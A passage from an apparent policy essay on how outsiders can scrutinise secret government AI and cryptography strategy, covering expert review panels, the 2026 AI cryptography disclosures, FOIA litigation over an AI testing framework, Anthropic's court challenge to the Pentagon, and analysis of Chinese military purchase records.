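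The NSA published the design in June 1998, which let everybody else check it. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Within about a day, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir could attack a version cut down to 16 rounds. Within months, working with Alex Biryukov, they could attack a 31-round version.

The panel was right when it told the public that Skipjack was strong. The attack on 31 rounds was only slightly faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ possible keys, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The reviewers also had only a few weeks, while Biham and his colleagues had months and used a technique new to open research.

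In 1998 the public learned how large Skipjack's security margin was. A cipher that resists attack at 32 rounds but fails, even barely, at 31 has a thin margin, and a bank choosing encryption to last for decades would want to know that. The five reviewers published no comparable figure. They may not have known it, or they may have thought they couldn't publish it without describing the design.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a more serious flaw elsewhere in the system when he tested a device that used the same scheme for holding keys. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the data field that let the police identify the right key. A user could therefore forge the field after about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tries and keep the encryption while locking the police out. Blaze had no clearance and didn't know how Skipjack worked. Brickell and colleagues had also reviewed parts of the system beyond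 the cipher, but their interim report reached conclusions only about the cipher, so it was not an approval of Clipper as a whole.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI has made this old argument urgent again. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details for others to check.

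Its next results concerned more important systems. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break much of today's encryption, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" standards that should resist it. Two of the main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers a new quantum attack on such problems. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026), researchers discussed the work at a closed meeting at MIT, and a cryptic post by an Anthropic employee added to rumours that the company had broken encryption.

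Two weeks after receiving the results, the cryptographers explained them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members from universities and industry. Structured lattices consist of *k* blocks of size *n*. If *k* stays fixed, the number of steps in the new attack grows roughly as

*n*^O(log *n*),

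which means that making the blocks larger adds much less security than people had believed. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. At that size the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones, which are themselves far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be nowhere near enough. CIRG therefore advised everyone to continue the move to the new standards, though it expects the attack to improve. It also asked the AI companies to publish which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried.

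CIRG had obvious gaps as an institution. It became widely known through a post by the same Anthropic employee, Steve Weis, who then had to explain that it wasn't an Anthropic group. Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG didn't say on its website how it chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic also decided which cryptographers saw the results early. None of this did much harm, because Anthropic published the papers on the day of the assessment, and a cryptographer who distrusted the group could repeat the work.

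Nobody outside can do that with the other findings. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA and two other government offices said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reports that neither the government nor the companies have named the affected systems or said whether the discoveries weaken them slightly or break them.

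Some outsiders know more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing on something "a big deal" and couldn't give all the details yet. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Prince advised people to assume that two of the most common types of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve, were affected. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian wrote that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, and risk losing access if they talk (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). Others had to guess. One respected programmer inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that somebody had found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

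If Soghoian is right, the government has already accepted the main drawback of a cleared panel, trusting outsiders with a secret, without getting a public verdict from them. A panel like the one of 1993 could at least publish roughly how many steps the new attack takes. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If the new attack took 2¹¹⁰, it would still be beyond any government, but at 2⁷⁰ a rich government could carry it out. Companies could plan much better if they knew which figure was closer. Attackers would also learn whether the attack was worth looking for, which is a reason to give a broad range or to wait until the most important systems have changed over.

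The government's next step is in dispute. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says the NSA has disputed the reports. Both accounts may be partly true, since an agency could ask for a pause in one line of research without wanting to slow AI in general.

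In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them. They said the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. But they defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories aren't the only ones looking.

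They cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing discovery. She argues that people trust modern encryption because researchers have attacked it openly for decades, and that nobody can assume a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

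Her case is stronger against lasting limits than against a short pause. If a rival would need another year to find the same weakness, six months without new results to steal could help the people replacing old systems. Only people with clearances can try to estimate whether a rival is a year or a week behind.

But lasting limits may be coming. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted cryptography research, and privileged access for itself to the discoveries. Anthropic has meanwhile barred all its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expects this to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but that isn't very reassuring, because academic cryptographers probably account for a tiny share of sessions anyway. Grubbs, a cryptographer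 at the University of Michigan, fears that the NSA could end up controlling independent research in his field, as it has tried to do before. He is describing the worst case, but if only the NSA and a few companies could use the best tools, even a panel of excellent cryptographers would struggle to check the NSA's claims.

### Reviews of a whole strategy

A panel's members and instructions shape its review of a strategy even more than its review of a cipher. A cipher either resists an attack or doesn't, but a strategy contains dozens of judgements, many of them about values or money.

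Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Legislators chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners and the executive branch chose three, so the departments under review did not pick most of their reviewers. The commissioners could receive classified briefings. The law required them to publish their reports but let them add a classified annex. A privacy group had to sue to see many of their working records.

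The commission's final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. Congress put many of its recommendations into the yearly defence acts. The commission also helped outsiders learn more about the government. Deeks drew on its staff for her account of how little officials understood AI.

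Its independence from industry was weaker. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and the other commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They recommended tens of billions of dollars in public spending on AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chairman, and that he had disclosed his holdings to the government but not to the public. The spending may still have been wise, and a commission without such people would have known far less about the technology. An economist could test the published argument for the spending, but she couldn't tell how much the commissioners had relied on secret briefings about China, or whether members with less to gain would have read those briefings the same way.

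Britain went further in 2024, when the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked three people from outside the government to lead its Strategic Defence Review: George Robertson, a former head of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a Russia expert who had worked in the White House. They had help from officials, took thousands of submissions from the public and industry, and held panels where experts challenged the defence ministry's ideas.

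They were only partly outsiders. Robertson had been a defence secretary in an earlier government of Starmer's party, and Barrons had held one of the top military commands. Starmer also required the reviewers to assume in advance that Britain would keep its nuclear weapons, put NATO first and raise defence spending to 2.5% of national income. Critics who wanted the money spent on something else had nobody on the review to argue for them.

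The review did better than almost any other panel at getting a reply. Ministers accepted all 62 recommendations on the day they published it, in June 2025. But they left how to pay for them to a separate investment plan, which they promised for that autumn and didn't deliver on time. A government can accept advice in full and still not act on it, but outsiders could see this delay because the recommendations and the deadline were both public.

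### Finding experts who are free to object

The United States has fewer standing panels of outside experts than it had in 2024. In the spring of 2025 the Pentagon dismissed the members of its advisory boards because it wanted fresh thinking. One of these boards, the Defense Science Board, had studied military technology since 1956, often with access to classified information. The Pentagon later merged it with the Defense Innovation Board to form a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The new members may well know more about AI than the old ones did, but they are aware that the defence secretary can dismiss them all at once.

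JASON is still working, though its survival was in doubt in 2019, when the Pentagon ended its contract and the NNSA took over. The summary of JASON's plutonium study (JASON, 2026) was originally marked for distribution only to the NNSA and its contractors. The NNSA later chose to release it, but the scientists could not have published it on their own.

JASON is also less obviously suited to AI than to plutonium. It has long drawn heavily on physicists, while the people who build the leading AI models work at a handful of companies. Its public study for the Pentagon in January 2017 described artificial general intelligence as a small area of research that had drawn attention out of proportion to its success. That was fair at the time but a poor guide to the next ten years. Nine years after the study, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on artificial general intelligence.

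NSPM-11 contains a plan to reach those people. In section 5(b), the White House gave the head of the government's personnel office 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the reserve to use private-sector talent as needed (*National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*). The deadline was only for starting the work, so the government could meet it without having established the reserve.

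The memorandum assigns these experts to support "Federal efforts". It doesn't mention reviewing or criticising the strategy or publishing anything, and it doesn't explain how the government would handle the experts' ties to their employers. Such a reserve could help an agency understand a model it is testing, but it would provide outside challenge only if officials chose to ask the reservists whether a plan was wrong.

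Finding enough outside experts who could be cleared would be difficult. A Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2024 and 2025, long enough for the leading AI companies to replace their best models. Many AI researchers are not American citizens, and non-citizens generally can't get a clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked researchers through a leading conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top group working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but ties to relatives abroad can still delay or block an application. The government's own specialists are concentrated in the agencies that outsiders would be reviewing. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them, which overlooks CAISI but is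 probably right about the hardest cyber work.

The shortage makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 Americans know enough about advanced models to review a classified test, and one in ten has the right clearance. If four-fifths of those 300 work for an AI company or for the agencies that run the test, 60 remain. Perhaps a dozen of them might also have expertise in cyber defence, and many of that dozen would hope for a job or a research grant from the companies or the agencies.

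Officials can exclude people with a financial interest or let them serve and disclose it. Excluding them protects the panel's independence but leaves it with less expertise, and the remaining members may have to rely on what the companies tell them. The Army took the second approach in June 2025, when it made four technology executives, including senior people from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. It said they would stay out of matters that affected their companies. Recusal is workable for a contract with one company, but much harder for a strategy that decides how fast the armed forces buy AI from all of them.

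If the reserve calls up an engineer from a leading laboratory to help with the secret threshold under the June 2026 order, she will know at once whether the hacking tasks are realistic, but she will also know the score that her employer's next model has to stay below. A retired engineer or a professor who takes no company money would often be a better choice, although their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date within months.

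## Records requests, declassification and the courts

Legislators and experts who read a secret strategy usually can't discuss it with outsiders. Someone without a clearance can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses. If the agency releases it, other critics can read it too.

### How a records case works

A requester writes to an agency and describes the records she wants. The agency has 20 working days to decide, or longer in unusual circumstances, and often misses the deadline. If she can show an urgent need to inform the public, she may ask the agency to handle her request ahead of others, and it must decide whether to do so within 10 days. If the agency refuses to release records, she can appeal to a more senior official there. If that fails, or the agency misses its deadline, she can sue.

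In court the agency has to justify withholding the records, and the requester doesn't have to explain why she wants them. But she has to argue about records she hasn't seen, so since *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision, judges have made agencies file a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and gives the legal exemption claimed for it. Officials add sworn statements about the harm they expect from release. The judge considers the question afresh, may read the records in private, and can order the agency to release any part that it can reasonably separate from the rest. Most judges decide from the index and the statements without reading the records.

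FOIA has nine exemptions, and Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order. A judge could in theory rule that an annex's assumption about export controls was improperly classified because publishing it would do no damage. In practice, judges mostly ask whether the agency's account of the damage is logical and plausible, and they seldom order the release of anything classified.

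Judges have some good reasons to defer to agencies about secrecy. A judge has no intelligence staff, and a fact that looks harmless to her may be revealing to a foreign analyst who can combine it with others. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges couldn't review whether a record was properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, but its negotiators told judges to give substantial weight to what agencies say about the harm disclosure would cause.

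The best-known warning against trusting the government's secrecy claims too much comes from a case that began before FOIA. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in a 1948 military plane crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and in 1953 the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report without a judge reading it. The government declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case, because even ordinary facts about the plane and its mission might have seemed sensitive in 1953.

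Judges do reject explanations that are too vague. In a 2025 ruling that the Department of Justice summarises, a judge found that the intelligence director's office had offered "little more than boilerplate language" to justify withholding two paragraphs.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute protects the information. The agency has to show only that the statute covers the record, not that releasing it would cause damage. A 1959 law, for example, lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. The NSA helps run the secret benchmark for AI models, so it could probably use that law to withhold even unclassified test records.

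Exemption 5 protects internal records that an agency could keep from an opponent in an ordinary lawsuit. These records include lawyers' advice, the president's communications with close advisers, and drafts and recommendations that officials write before a decision. Protection for drafts and recommendations lasts 25 years and generally doesn't cover a policy once the agency has adopted it.

### The suit over the framework for testing AI models

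On 7 August 2026, four days after an official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested it from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group also asked which companies took part, how officials chose the "trusted partners" that get models early, and what law allowed this. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry share information about software flaws. The group left out the classified benchmark and threshold so that the case wouldn't depend on the material the government could most easily justify withholding.

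The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. Treasury and the export control bureau didn't answer the request for faster processing in time. OSTP asked the group to resend its request by another route. Limited capacity probably explains some of this. OSTP (2026) had reported having two full-time FOIA staff that February, and the cyber director's office hadn't proposed its FOIA rules until March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

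The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a full search within two weeks and the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month. It wanted the records quickly partly because legal protections on which GOLD EAGLE relied would expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Developers also release new models every few weeks or months, so by the time an ordinary case finished, several would have passed through a review that outsiders could not examine.

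OSTP responded within two weeks with 132 pages, which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reviewed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Officials had greyed out nearly everything of interest. The visible text showed, unsurprisingly, that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

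On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they reached an agreement that month, but that the government then declined to produce the key documents. The government explained why in a letter of 30 October, with a Vaughn index covering all four offices. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, describes the index record by record in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

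| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

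Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government said it could not release a single sentence of the 60 pages.

Outsiders can still learn something from the index. The earliest message to a company is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had settled the rules. The message may concern GPT-5.6, whose limited preview OpenAI began the next day, or equally Anthropic's Mythos, which had returned to some partners before its general release. The government says the partners' names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, so it appears that companies proposed their own customers and officials approved them. The only record the government produced on the framework's legal basis was a draft written before the president signed the June order. Perhaps nobody wrote a finished legal opinion,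 or perhaps the Justice Department, which Protect Democracy didn't sue, has one.

### Was the framework classified?

In August, the White House official indicated to Axios that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed before the refusal, pointed out that the president's June order doesn't make the framework secret either. But by the end of October the government was claiming Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information.

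The official may have been wrong or thinking of only part of the document. Officials may also have classified it later. The classification order allows this even after a request arrives, but only one document at a time, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part or direct the work. Or a few lines in the seven pages, such as a reference to the threshold, may really be secret, in which case the government would have to explain why it can't remove them and release the rest.

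A judge could settle much of this without deciding how dangerous the framework is. Classified documents must carry a declassification date and the name or position of the person who classified them, and the judge could ask when and why that person made the decision. The judge could also ask about the classification level. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter warns of "grave damage to national security", which matches neither Secret (serious damage) nor Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage), though this may just be loose drafting.

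The August remark probably isn't enough by itself to win the case. Courts in Washington treat a secret as already public only if the government has officially disclosed the same specific information. An anonymous quotation in a news story isn't an official disclosure, and the official revealed nothing about the framework's contents. The remark is more useful as evidence that the framework wasn't classified at the start of August, though the government can rebut that by producing a properly marked copy from that time.

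The other grounds for withholding the framework also have weaknesses. Exemption 5 covers records that stay inside the government, but Semafor reported that the White House had previewed the framework to selected technology companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from outside groups as internal records when the groups were seeking a government benefit for themselves. AI companies have an interest in how the government will treat their products. The government can still argue that the framework reflects the president's communications with his advisers. The privilege for those communications can cover final documents as well as drafts.

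The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats. That law protects certain information that companies give the government, so it seems unlikely to cover rules the government wrote for them. The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names, because companies normally keep customer lists private and thieves could use a published list to work out where to look for an unreleased model. But those reasons don't justify withholding the criteria for choosing partners.

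No court appeared to have publicly ruled on any of these claims by early December. The suit had produced a complete index within two months, which is quick for FOIA, but almost none of the policy. A second AI case was under way by September. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of a news organisation that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI.

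### Earlier cases and what they mean for an annex

A presidential annex would be harder to get than the framework. FOIA applies to agencies, and courts have held that the president and the National Security Council aren't agencies. A requester therefore has to ask a department that received a copy, then convince a judge that the copy belongs to the department.

In June 2009, the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for National Security Presidential Directive 54, a secret directive on cybersecurity that President George W. Bush had signed in January 2008. EPIC sued in February 2010. In October 2013, Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the NSA's copy wasn't an agency record, because the White House had kept control over how the NSA could use and distribute it. EPIC appealed, and the NSA released the directive in June 2014, before the appeals court ruled.

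The same argument could defeat a request for either AI annex, since the White House presumably limits who may copy or share them. Even if it didn't, the request could take five years, as the Bush case did. Biden's memorandum was in force for about nineteen months, so at that pace a critic would have received its annex more than three years after Trump replaced the policy.

Two months after Howell's ruling, Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle of the same court ruled more favorably for requesters, ordering the government to release an unclassified directive on foreign aid. President Obama had signed it in 2010 and published only a summary. When the Center for Effective Government, a transparency group, asked for the full text, the government claimed that the president's communications with his advisers were privileged. Huvelle read the directive in private before ordering its release. Agencies had circulated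 it widely and were using it to guide their work, and she objected to what she called "secret law". The government released it early in 2014.

That ruling may help Protect Democracy if the government loses its argument under Exemption 1, because the framework is also a finished policy that officials have shared and used. It does little for anyone seeking a properly classified annex. They might do better to ask departments for the unclassified parts of the progress reports they were due to send the president in July 2025. Because the departments wrote those reports themselves, they would find it harder to argue that the records belong to the White House, though they could still claim the president's privilege.

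EPIC did better against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which argued that FOIA didn't apply to it. In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it did. The following June, he ruled that the commission also had to obey the law on advisory committees and open its meetings to the public unless it had a legal reason to close them. The commission, which had met behind closed doors for more than a year, then began holding public meetings, so outsiders could comment on draft recommendations before it finished its work.

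The records came more slowly. EPIC had requested them on 11 September 2019, and OSTP (2021) sent its final response on 83 pages that had come from OSTP on 18 March 2021, more than two weeks after the commission published its final report. If Congress or the president sets up another commission on AI strategy, critics can cite McFadden's rulings to demand its agendas and working papers, but not to get an annex that the commissioners read in a secure room.

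### Asking for declassification, or waiting for it

Anyone can also use mandatory declassification review. The requester names a specific document, and the agency must check whether it still needs protection. If the agency refuses, or takes more than a year, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel also hears challenges from people with clearances, and its members come from the main security departments, the Justice Department and the National Archives.

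In its first two decades, starting in 1996, the panel released about seven in ten of the documents it ruled on, at least in part. Most of those documents were historical, and requesters presumably appealed when they thought the agency's case was weak, so a recent AI strategy would probably have a lower chance of release. Appeals can also wait for years. Requesters can't challenge the panel's decision in court, although agencies can appeal it to the president.

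The order exempts documents that originated with the sitting president or his White House staff. This review therefore cannot cover Trump's annex, if it exists, until he leaves office. Biden's annex lost that protection on 20 January 2025, so a requester could now ask a department holding a copy to review it. Trump's officials might care less about protecting the previous administration's secrets, but they would hesitate to release anything that still guides their own policy.

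Classification also expires. When officials first classify information, they must choose a date or event after which it no longer needs protection. If they can't, the limit is ten years, unless they decide the information is sensitive enough to need up to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year they turn 25.

| Route | Biden's annex of October 2024 | Trump's annex, if officials completed it in 2026 |
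|---|---|---|
| FOIA request to a department with a copy | Open now | Open now |
| Mandatory declassification review | Open since January 2025 | After Trump leaves office |
| FOIA request for the former president's own records | January 2030, or as late as January 2037 if he restricted them | January 2034, or as late as January 2041 |
| Automatic declassification at 25 years | 31 December 2049 | 31 December 2051 |
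| Usual limit if an agency gets an exemption | 2074 | 2076 |

Agencies can get exemptions from automatic declassification at 25 years for information that would, for example, identify a human source, reveal a war plan still in effect or weaken codes in use. At 50 years the grounds are much narrower, mainly human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction, but a few records can stay secret beyond 75 years. Even once records are automatically declassified, archivists have to process the pages before anyone can read them.

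By the end of 2049, historians may be able to check whether Biden's officials were right about China's progress in AI. This could teach later governments about forecasting, but it would come too late to change policies that depended on those forecasts. An official with declassification authority can declassify the records much sooner if she decides that the public interest outweighs the damage from disclosure. The order describes such cases as exceptional and gives outsiders no right to demand early declassification on these grounds.

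British law gives requesters more scope than American law to argue that disclosure is in the public interest. A US judge who accepts that a record is properly classified can't order its release on the grounds that the public needs it. A British department that withholds most kinds of national security information must show that the public interest in secrecy is greater than the public interest in disclosure. Requesters can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. But anything that comes from or relates to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ is exempt without any public interest test, and that exemption would cover a good deal of AI strategy.

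### Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon

Courts can test a security claim more closely when someone sues over a decision the government has announced. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating the company a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from doing business with it. Because Hegseth relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

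On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the California case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, then compared its stated reasons with the evidence and with what officials had done.

The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government's main worry had been that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military installed it. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust the company, partly because it had criticised them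 in the press.

Their conduct made this hard to believe. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Immediately afterwards, his department was still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin called the officials' argument an "empty invocation of national security" and concluded that they had punished the company for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

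The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other statute, ruling for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

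Much of the case depended on the meaning of "supply chain risk". The statute describes someone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile actors working in secret. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority judged the company by what it did and considered its motives irrelevant. A supplier willing and able to enforce limits on how the military used its product could therefore count as a risk, even if it had announced those limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case, but its worry about the majority's reading is reasonable, since many software licences restrict how customers may use the product.

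The judges also drew different conclusions from the opacity of AI models. Lin thought that if every advanced model is a black box, the government couldn't single out Anthropic's. At the May hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested the technology's unpredictability could help justify the Pentagon's caution. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

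Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, could prove the harm, and could make officials file their reasons. A company harmed by a classified annex may have none of these advantages. For example, an exporter that loses a licence because of an assumption in the annex that its chips will reach a rival's army may never learn about the assumption. Courts require plaintiffs to show that the policy they are challenging has harmed them or is about to. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Even if plaintiffs meet this requirement, the government can ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret, relying on the ruling about the 1948 plane crash.

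Judges are also reluctant to choose between policies. They can decide whether officials classified a paper properly, followed the required procedure or punished someone for speaking, but a strategy can pass all those tests and still be bad. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to pick its AI supplier, and the Washington court left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, which was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon before the lawsuits.

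## Challenge by people who cannot see the documents

Most critics of a secret AI strategy will never hold a clearance, sit on a panel or win a legal case for access to the records. They can still piece the plan together from public records, challenge its reasoning, or rely on insiders to object or leak. Expertise makes up for the missing document much more when checking some parts of the strategy than others.

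### Reading the purchase records

An army that wants to buy from private companies has to tell them what it needs. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used this to study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, collecting 66,207 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a third announced the winner of an equipment contract, and 18,354 of those announcements were public.

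The researchers searched the public contracts for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the public contracts. Of these, 121 were for autonomous vehicles and 63 for intelligence and surveillance.

A keyword search of the records misses a lot. Officials had marked 16,294 of them, about a quarter, confidential or secret. The largest AI contract with a published price was worth only $3 million, so the big weapons programmes are probably among the classified records. The search also overlooks AI systems whose names don't contain the keywords, and it can count products that are marketed as "intelligent" but contain little AI.

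The spending estimate is less reliable than the count of contracts. China spends about $86 billion a year on military equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues assumed that AI's share of that money matches its 1.9% share of contracts, which gives $1.6 billion, and they treat this figure as a minimum. But the contracts with published prices averaged $240,000, and at that price all 343 AI contracts would total only about $82 million, or 5% of the estimate. Secret programmes could make the true figure higher, but if AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment contract, $1.6 billion could be too high.

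The list of suppliers is more useful for challenging American strategy. CSET found that only 8% of the 273 companies selling AI equipment to the PLA appeared on American export control and sanctions lists, and that some were in the business of reselling foreign parts. One supplier's translation products ran on Nvidia processors. If a classified annex assumes that export controls keep American chips away from the Chinese military, an outsider can use these findings to dispute that assumption without reading the annex.

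The 2021 study found that most suppliers were young private companies. CSET's later *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* looked at 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned companies and research institutes with military ties made up eleven of the fifteen top winners. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 unclassified requests from the same two years and found no major weapons systems among them. The requests have since disappeared from the internet. Partly for that reason, and partly because the material is sensitive, Probasco and colleagues quote the requests without giving references, so a reader who doubts a quotation has to write to them.

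The same method would reveal a good deal about the United States, which publishes most of its unclassified contracts. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders could use such records to identify suppliers and track spending, although secret contracts would be missing too.

American agencies also publish inventories of the AI they use. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traces their growth from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. But the rules leave out national security systems, and neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies have to list their individual uses. The Chinese records show that the PLA's submarine academy bought AI to filter out interfering signals, but readers can't learn from the American inventories whether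 the US Navy does the same.

Even for civilian entries, what agencies must report depends on how they label each use. In 2024 agencies described 272 uses as affecting people's rights or safety. A year later 44 of these fell outside the new "high-impact" category, so the agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Das and colleagues found that most of the 44 entries gave either no reason or a stock sentence.

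Purchase records show what an army wants and who sells it, but rarely why the army wants it, when its leaders would use it, or what they believe about their rivals.

### The missile defence debate of 1969

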